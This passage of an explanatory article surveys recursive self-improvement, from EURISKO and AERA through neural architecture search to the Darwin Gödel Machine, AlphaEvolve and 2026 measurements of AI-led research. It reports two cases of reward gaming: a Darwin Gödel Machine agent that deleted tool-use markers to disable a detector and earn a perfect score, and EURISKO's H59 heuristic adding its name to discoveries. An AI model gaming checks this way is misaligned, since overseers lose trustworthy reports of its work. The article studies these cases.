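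On SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix reported faults in real software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks with the same language model. The model never changed, so all the gains came from the agents using it better, for instance because they learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts and pick the best.

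Small details of these changes mattered, which helps explain why tests succeeded where proof was impractical. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point to two agents that both tried to make editing more precise. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%, a difference nobody could have derived from axioms.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a 50-task sample, on which the first agent scored 14%.

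| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version the agents improved, but the agent rewriting them stayed the same, and the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained 30, so about 11 points came from letting improved agents make the later changes. On the Polyglot sample the difference was 10 points. Three runs of the full system on that sample averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes.

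This is evidence that gains in coding ability fed back into self-improvement, but it does not show that r reached 1. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice the cost of the weaker versions. People had also chosen and held constant the language model, the tests, the rule for selecting parents and the procedure for suggesting improvements.

The changes found on SWE-bench carried over well to another language model and another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot, however, raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by only about one point each, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalize across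 models.

Tests also create an incentive to cheat. In a separate experiment, the team tried to stop agents from reporting that they had used a tool when they had not. Their detector looked for markers that the software added to its records whenever an agent used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. A Gödel machine would be vulnerable to the same failure. If its designers had defined utility as the detector's score, it could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

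### The successors of 2025 and 2026

A basic assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that agents with high test scores are also good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), a team that included Schmidhuber, examined this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak link. The correlation between the Darwin system's estimate of an agent's promise and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

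Their own system scores an agent by adding up the tests passed by the agent and all its descendants, then dividing by the number they took. Suppose an agent passes 5 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 8 of 10 each. Its score is 21/30, or 70%. Another agent that passes 7 of 10 but has two offspring that pass 4 of 10 each scores 15/30, or 50%, so the system would usually build on the first agent. The correlations for this measure were 0.78 and 0.63.

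On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin system reached 53.3% from the same starting point. The gap is only two tasks, which is weak evidence about which system finds better agents. The saving in computing time is more impressive, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin system used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks outside that set, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

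Wang and colleagues proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each family's potential could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. However, they assumed that the Gödel machine's proofs used no resources, which removes the largest practical problem with the original. The real system has only estimates based on past tests. The theorem gives a reason to judge agents by their descendants, but does not extend Schmidhuber's guarantee to the new system.

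*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed another limit of the Darwin system, its fixed procedure for suggesting improvements, by making that procedure part of the program the agent can edit. This matters most outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The new system matched the Darwin one on coding and did better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It also added a lasting memory and a way of tracking its own performance.

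The resulting agents still produced better graders when the team moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the agents that makes improvements rather than the part that does the tasks, so this result is closer to recursive self-improvement than a higher coding score would be. But the language models and tests were fixed, and the team says the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

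Other groups have varied what the program changes and when. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), another descendant, evolves coding agents by comparing them.

### What the original design still needs

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, so the time blind search takes is no longer the main obstacle. In the earlier example, a trained model that picked the right instruction half the time at each of the 30 steps would need about 2³⁰ attempts on average (roughly a billion). At a thousand attempts a second, that would take 12 days instead of trillions of years.

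Even a better prover needs the right statement to prove, which is easy to specify for some rewrites. For example, a machine could adopt a new version of a subroutine after proving that it always gives the same answers as the old one in fewer steps. A Gödel machine limited to such rewrites looks feasible, but its gains would probably shrink like those of the compiler that optimizes itself, because it would only do the same things faster.

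To prove that a rewrite will make an AI better at research or at running a company, designers would need axioms about the world, a formal definition of success and a usable description of the AI. A modern language model consists of billions of learned numbers. The arithmetic is known exactly, but nobody has a short set of rules from which to prove how a change would affect the model's work. And if the rewrite changed how the machine finds or checks proofs, the machine would again face the Löbian obstacle.

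Designers could require a proof for properties they can state exactly, such as that a new version cannot write to files outside a permitted folder, and use tests to judge whether the new version does its job better. They would lose Schmidhuber's guarantee that every rewrite is an improvement, but they would not have to axiomatize the whole world.

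## EURISKO and AERA: programs that rewrote parts of themselves

Programs that edited parts of themselves were running long before Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which nobody built as designed. The best known is EURISKO, which Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976.

EURISKO grew out of Douglas Lenat's doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. By modifying and combining concepts, it arrived at the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples. Applying it to divisors led AM to the prime numbers, which have only two.

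After about 200 discoveries, AM became less productive. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of AM's new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM could invent concepts but not change its heuristics, and those written for sets worked poorly in number theory. Lenat wanted the next program to write better heuristics for itself.

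### Rules that other rules can edit

EURISKO (Lenat, 1983) stored each concept as a "unit", a record with labelled slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for its type, power and worth (rated from 0 to 1,000). In simulated battles, armour stopped energy guns easily, so the program lowered their worth from 500 to 100. Heuristics were also units, with slots for their conditions and actions, so a heuristic for generalizing concepts could generalize another heuristic.

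Lenat gives the example of a heuristic he calls H12. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might apply and a slower test of whether it really did. H12's quick test joined its conditions with "and", so all of them had to hold. H12 had often worked, and another heuristic was to generalize anything that often worked, so EURISKO made a copy of H12 with "or" in place of "and".

The copy passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often, so the change had not helped. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. The program followed each new rule only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually made that rule permanent. It had improved the way it made later changes, which is one step of recursive self-improvement.

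### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its fleet tournament, each player spent a trillion credits on up to 100 ships, following more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most human players would enter. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles, and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, some 10,000 battles.

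The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet. In a typical battle, the final fleet lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, while the opponent lost 19 of its 20.

The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although Lenat had never played before. The organizers then changed the rules, removing most of the fleet's advantages. EURISKO designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships without armour, and won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

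Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the tournament wins and EURISKO 40%. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The split is only his impression, but it means the tournaments do not show what EURISKO could do unaided.

Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. The first hit on a crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat said that little of this would apply to real navies.

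EURISKO's second win is better evidence of self-improvement than its first, because an earlier gain helped to produce it, though only within one game. In 1981 the program wrote a general rule that the best design choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. In 1982 this rule quickly led it to a ship with almost no defences, and the last opponent resigned because of such ships.

### The rule that took credit, and why progress stalled

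One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why, so he watched it run. Whenever the program made a highly rated discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the scoring system rewarded it. Because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any ordinary safeguard, Lenat created a small protected core that they could not edit. More than 40 years later, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited the same kind of weakness, getting a perfect score by disabling a detector.

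Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control code, which chose what to work on next, in a form that the program could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. In 500 hours of running on mathematics, EURISKO produced about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat traced much of the difficulty to the way the programs stored their concepts. AM defined each concept with short code in the programming language LISP. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, amounted to "x is a set, and every member of x is a set". Replacing "set" with "list" gives "x is a list, and every member of x is a list", which is also a sensible concept. LISP suited mathematics so well that small changes made almost at random to short definitions often produced meaningful new ones.

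Blind changes to code stopped working as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Heuristics were even harder to change this way because their conditions or actions could fill more than a page, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat split heuristics into dozens of smaller slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. However, he made many of these divisions himself. EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, so it would have had to keep redesigning its own vocabulary of slots to avoid stalling.

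In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown returned to this problem and asked where the meaning of such programs' discoveries "really resides". They concluded that representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas, is crucial. If so, some of AM's apparent mathematical insight came from the people who designed LISP.

This explanation is plausible, but it was Lenat's second. He had first proposed that AM lacked heuristics suited to its new concepts, but adding some had raised its success rate only slightly. In a message to an online discussion group, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared", though he credited Lenat with trying to explain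 AM's problems.

Other researchers could not easily check EURISKO because Lenat kept its code private and later said he had no copy. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were found in November 2023 in an archive of Stanford's computers, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. The code now runs again, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for trying it.

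People can use the Stanford files to check how the heuristics worked, but repeating the tournament results would be harder. The tournament runs used Xerox machines, so the files may not contain the same version. The process also depended on Lenat's daily choices about which rules to keep.

### AERA: learning an interview by watching

The Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA) was designed to keep changing itself without such daily corrections. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, described it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. AERA starts from a small "seed" of code and knowledge. In the team's simpler experiment, the seed contained a few commands, such as "grab" and "point at", some categories of input, such as colour and speech, and basic facts about what the commands do. It also contained a few goals, including pleasing the interviewer,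 which the team defined as getting a "thank you" or another question.

Everything AERA learns takes the form of small models that link a cause to an effect. For example, a model might state that if a hand is holding a cube and the hand moves, the cube moves too. AERA can run this model forwards to predict where the cube will go, or backwards to turn the goal of moving the cube into the smaller goal of grabbing it first.

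AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly:

1. It collects the events that came before the surprise.
2. It removes events that existing models already explain.
3. It builds candidate models on the assumption that one of the remaining events was the cause.
4. It gives the candidates a low reliability rating, so that they have little influence at first.
5. It raises or lowers the ratings as predictions succeed or fail, and deletes models that do badly.

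AERA can make such changes without the proof a Gödel machine would need, because each change is small and a bad model soon loses its influence.

To test the design, two of the developers held conversations through avatars in a virtual room while AERA received their speech and movements. AERA then took the place of one of them. In the simpler experiment, an interviewer told an interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres, using phrases such as "put it there" while pointing. In the other, the pair held a television-style interview about recycling, with six objects on the table and a vocabulary of 100 words. The team gave AERA no grammar for the interview.

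| Task | Time spent watching | Turns watched | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks | About 2.5 minutes | About 17 | 0 |
| Recycling interview | About 20 hours | About 8,000 | 0 |

AERA could play either role in both tasks. It formed correct sentences, pointed at the right objects and took turns at suitable moments. In one test, the interview had a time limit, and AERA had watched the human interviewer interrupt as the limit approached. When AERA took over as interviewer, the interviewee deliberately spent longer than usual on the first questions, which AERA had never observed. It predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted the interviewee.

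This was impressive for a system that started with so little knowledge of conversation, but the test was narrow. AERA's partner in the interviews was one of the developers it had watched, and the team looked for errors by inspecting tens of minutes of video for each role. The results do not show how AERA would have performed with a stranger or on another subject.

The increase in observation time also suggests that AERA may scale poorly. The interview used roughly eight times as many words as the block task but required about 480 times as much observation. Nivel and colleagues attributed the increase to the number of possible sentences. They acknowledged that they did not yet have the evidence that AERA could scale up, which they would need to claim self-improvement in general.

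AERA was still under development in 2026. Its code is public as OpenAERA, with documentation and examples. Thórisson's web page at Reykjavik University describes the past decade's work as steps towards systems that program themselves. The design has also influenced other projects. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for part of another AGI system, compares its self-editing rules to AERA's models but rejects some of AERA's choices about how to represent and learn them.

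### How close the two programs came to seed AI

A seed AI must be able to rewrite itself and use each improvement to make further improvements. EURISKO and AERA could each do part of this.

| | EURISKO | AERA in the 2013 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What it changed | Concepts, heuristics, kinds of slot and some of its own LISP functions | The models it used to predict and plan |
| What stayed fixed | The protected core and, in practice, the control code | The program that runs the models, the method of building them and the top-level goals |
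| Evidence that gains fed further gains | A few cases, such as the "nearly extreme" rule | Better models could guide later learning, but the team did not measure whether learning sped up |
| Help from people | Lenat's daily selection of rules | The seed and the demonstrations |

AERA was less open to change than EURISKO, partly by choice. Nivel and colleagues wanted to build controllers for machines such as robots and power grids, and these controllers would have to respect their designers' limits after leaving the laboratory. If AERA could rewrite the part that manages its motivations, it might remove those limits, so the team prevented it from changing that part. Lenat, by contrast, had added a protected core to EURISKO only after H59 appeared. The title of a shorter paper on AERA, *Bounded seed-AGI*, makes the restriction explicit.

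The method of building models was also fixed, which limited what AERA could learn. It could fit only simple linear equations, such as those for an object moving at constant speed. It also had trouble with hidden causes and could not design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. The team had built a way for AERA to monitor and adjust its own operation, but did not use it in the interview experiments.

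*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) draws a general lesson from the *Hyperagents* work. A program improved by a fixed improver inherits the improver's limits, and adding another fixed improver above it only moves the problem up a level. The lesson fits AERA well. But EURISKO stalled even though its heuristics could edit one another, so removing the fixed improver is not enough unless the program also has a good source of changes.

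Language models have supplied much of what EURISKO lacked. They learn from large amounts of human-written code which changes are likely to make sense, so they can edit long programs without first dividing them into three-line pieces. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine still could not improve the language model it relied on to make its improvements.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy collects several reasons why self-improving software might stop improving, some of which come from the tasks themselves. Researchers have solved checkers, so no program can play it better than the best existing ones, and some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. For other problems, he expects better answers to come only from more hardware. Neither EURISKO nor AERA came close enough to these limits for them to explain why progress stopped.

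Testing is a more practical difficulty. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it behaves in a certain way, such as intelligently. Yampolskiy accepts that this matters less for programs designed with a known purpose. Even then, a self-improving system would have to recognize intelligence greater than its own, and nobody knows how to test for that. EURISKO had an easier version of this problem, since it could not reliably tell a useful rule from one that, like H59, had altered the records.

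Yampolskiy also worries that errors will build up. A bug that does no immediate harm can survive testing and pass to later versions, until several such bugs together break the program or distort its evaluation of the next version. EURISKO had some trouble of this kind when it found LISP functions that were faster than the ones it was using but sometimes unsafe, and damaged its own working environment by using them.

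His argument about self-understanding is less convincing. He suggests that a program might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. The intelligence needed for self-understanding might also grow faster than the intelligence gained, so that a program that could analyse itself at the start would later lose the ability. But a program may not need to understand all of itself to improve a part. Programmers regularly improve software that no single person fully understands, and AERA added and removed models without analysing the whole system. The argument is stronger against a program replacing its entire method, but neither EURISKO nor AERA did this.

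## Neural architecture search and the automation of AI research

EURISKO and AERA edited rules and models that a person could read. By the mid-2010s, most progress in AI came from neural networks, whose abilities depend on millions of numbers set automatically during training. People still had to choose the number of layers, the size of each layer and how the layers connect. Neural architecture search gives these decisions to an algorithm. In the late 2010s, it was the work people most often described as AI building AI.

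### A network that designs networks

The best-known example came from Google. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. The controller was a small recurrent network, which produces a list one item at a time and bases each item on the earlier ones. To design an image classifier, the system repeated four steps:

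1. The controller listed the choices for each layer: the height and width of its filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into it.
2. The system built this network and trained it with 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. It tested the network on another 5,000 images. The reward was the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed, which exaggerates the differences between good designs.
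4. It adjusted the controller so that choices leading to high rewards became more likely.

The last step used a standard rule from reinforcement learning. If θ stands for the controller's adjustable numbers, R for the reward and b for a running average of earlier results, then:

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(design)

The final term is the direction to move θ to make the design more probable. A design that beats the average makes R − b positive, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat those choices. A below-average design has the opposite effect.

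Zoph and Le tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. After training 12,800 designs and tuning the best, they had a network that mislabelled 3.65% of the test images. The best earlier human-designed network of a similar kind mislabelled 3.74%, a difference of nine images in 10,000. Another human-designed network mislabelled only 3.46%, but it used a method of saving parameters that Zoph and Le had not tried, so they did not consider the comparison exact.

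In a second experiment, the controller designed a cell, the repeated unit of a recurrent network, for predicting the next word in a text. The resulting network had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between, so lower is better. The new cell also slightly improved Google's translation system without further tuning.

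The search ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The usual figure for its length is 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, but *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about 1,000 papers, gives two weeks, which would halve the total.

The amount of computation required soon fell. For *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Le and two colleagues had the controller design only two small groups of layers, then stacked copies of them to make the full network. That search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. In 2018, a method called ENAS needed less than a day on a single GPU. It used weight sharing, in which all the candidate designs reuse one set of learned numbers, so the system does not have to train each design from scratch.

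### How much people had already decided

Zoph and Le also changed some of the controller's designs by hand, which gives an idea of how much of the accuracy came from the search.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|
| Controller's 15-layer design | 5.50% |
| The same, with skip connections between all layers | 5.56% |
| The same, with no skip connections | 7.97% |
| Controller's 39-layer design | 4.47% |
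| The same, after the researchers added 40 filters to each layer | 3.65% |

Skip connections carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. People had invented them and included them among the controller's options. Removing them from the 15-layer design raised the error by almost 2.5 percentage points, but connecting all the layers to each other raised it by only 0.06 points, so the controller's choice of where to place them prevented about six errors per 10,000 images. The headline error rate of 3.65% also depended on the extra filters, without which the controller's best design had a higher error rate than the human one.

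An algorithm's search space is the set of designs it can produce. In the 15-layer case, the controller had four options each for filter height, filter width and number of filters, or 64 combinations per layer. That gives 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, designs before counting skip connections. But all of them were convolutional networks, a type people had already found to work well on images.

Researchers can measure how much a search method adds by comparing it with random search, which trains designs picked at random and keeps the best. Zoph and Le did this for word prediction, and their controller found better cells than random search did. But in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search with early stopping of unpromising designs did at least as well as ENAS, a later method, on both image classification and word prediction.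 Random search with weight sharing did better still and was competitive with the leading methods.

Random search can only do this if good designs are common. If a fraction p of the designs in a space are good, the chance of finding at least one in n random picks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 picks, that chance is 95% if p is 1%, but only 0.03% if p is one in a million. So the result suggests that much of the credit belonged to the people who designed the space. Learned search may still be useful, since Zoph and Le's controller had beaten random search in a space that people had narrowed less.

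Li and Talwalkar also checked recent papers from leading conferences and found that the published material was not enough to reproduce any of the searches exactly. Most reported only the best design, apparently from a single run, so a small lead over a rival method could have been luck.

### AutoML-Zero

One response was to build less human knowledge into the search space. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by a Google team that again included Le, searched over whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program made of basic mathematical operations, with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The search began with empty programs, then repeatedly changed them at random and kept the ones that performed best.

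Most random programs are useless, so it was not obvious that this would work. Yet on artificial data, evolution found neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Some searches started from an existing algorithm, which evolution adapted to the task. When a program had to avoid memorizing its examples, evolution added something like dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When it had to learn faster, evolution added a learning rate that shrinks over time.

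These are all techniques that people already used, and the tasks were small, such as telling two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. AutoML-Zero is stronger evidence than Zoph and Le's work that a search can find good ideas nobody has given it, but its discoveries were much further behind the best human designs.

### Why none of these was a seed AI

A seed AI has to use each improvement to make the next one. Zoph and Le's controller got better at choosing designs during a run, but the classifiers it designed could only classify images, so they could not improve the next search.

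The recurrent cell was the one product that could have gone back into the process. The controller was a recurrent network built from LSTMs, a common type of cell, and it had designed a cell that outperformed the LSTM at predicting words. Zoph and Le did not report rebuilding the controller with the new cell, and the controller in their 2017 paper still used an LSTM. A cell that is good at predicting words might not have improved the controller's designs anyway. These projects produced a first gain and then stopped, so r, the ratio of each gain to the one before, was zero.

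AutoML-Zero came no closer in this respect, because the learning algorithms it produced could not change the code that altered and selected them. In each project, people also chose the goal, the data and the building blocks, and decided when to stop.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator. AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, whereas the language models in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine make informed guesses about what to change.

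*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists several uses in computing, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve improved a routine used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve's developers reported that the new routine was 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it had sped up the training of the models its successors would run on.

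AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was the kind of feedback that architecture search had lacked, but it was small. If AlphaEvolve cut another 1% with every new generation of Gemini, training would still take about 90% of the original time after ten generations. Faster training also does not make a model better at finding further savings unless Google uses the saved time for more training.

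People still had to specify AlphaEvolve's goal. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, reports that these users spent many months refining their instructions, because they often discovered hidden constraints only after seeing early results.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

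By 2026 general-purpose models were doing much of the everyday work at AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how the staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 to 5 on a scale proposed by the research institute Epoch AI. At level 4, the AI does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise,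 and at level 5 it needs no people. No work reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

The rise since February is too steep to be only an artefact of the method, but the 26% is a rough figure because Claude models both gathered the evidence and graded it. It is also a share of work rather than a measure of speed. If 26% of a job took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be higher because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

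Anthropic's employees gave higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

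METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled trial in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and because it compared only two AI models, it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

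Outsiders struggle to check what happens inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually full access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

### Choosing experiments

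Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this ability separately from coding, using eight open-ended AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data for language models. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

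The main score, the "compute multiplier", is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

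Models were becoming much quicker at reaching good results, but the quality of their final results rose much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None of these, and none of the human experts' submissions, included a component that was new to the literature, so problems that fit on one GPU for 40 hours may not require invention. More important limits are that the researchers had chosen the problems and that the models could check their progress with a clear, fast score. When the team withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

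### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Anthropic's leaders have given different answers on whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and stated, "We are not there yet." According to a Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that September for slowing AI development, partly because recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry.

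These statements are compatible if Amodei meant the start of a process and the June article was about its end point. People are clearly already using AI to build better AI, which Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement. No company has reported direct recursive improvement, which needs no people. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly the indirect kind is turning into the direct kind, and it depends mostly on human direction and computing power.

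People are becoming less necessary to AI research, the argument goes, because much of it is routine. *When AI builds itself* argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at such work when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic repeatedly tests how much models can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

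Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

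Agents have done much worse without a score to aim for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the test is closer to real research than tasks with automatic scoring. Epoch AI's early results are similar, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so.

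The evidence on judgement is mixed as well. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers were known to have gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So models can often suggest a better next step when a session is going wrong, but they are not yet reliable enough to direct one.

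Computing power could limit the process even if models learned to direct research well, because experiments take time on hardware however quickly someone designs them. Suppose a share c of the work cannot be sped up and the rest becomes s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then:

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, so the total speedup can never exceed 1/c. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times what its staff had reported. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that about five times would be enough. In the formula, 40 corresponds to a c of about 49% and 5 to a c of about 37%. A modest difference in c, the share of research that has to wait for hardware, therefore changes the required gain eightfold, and nobody has measured c well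 enough to settle the disagreement.

Choosing better experiments is one way around the limit, since a lab that needs half as many gets its answers in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and the probability that r would stay at or above 1 rose from 51% to 88%. With r at or above 1, improvements in choosing experiments could sustain accelerating progress on their own. They call the calculation naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that results from one GPU carry over to the thousands that a leading company uses.

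Measuring r directly would require holding hardware and human help constant while each model improved the next. The leading companies have kept adding hardware and staff, so their overall rate of progress cannot show how much of each gain came from the previous one.

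## OpenCog and the surveys of AGI projects

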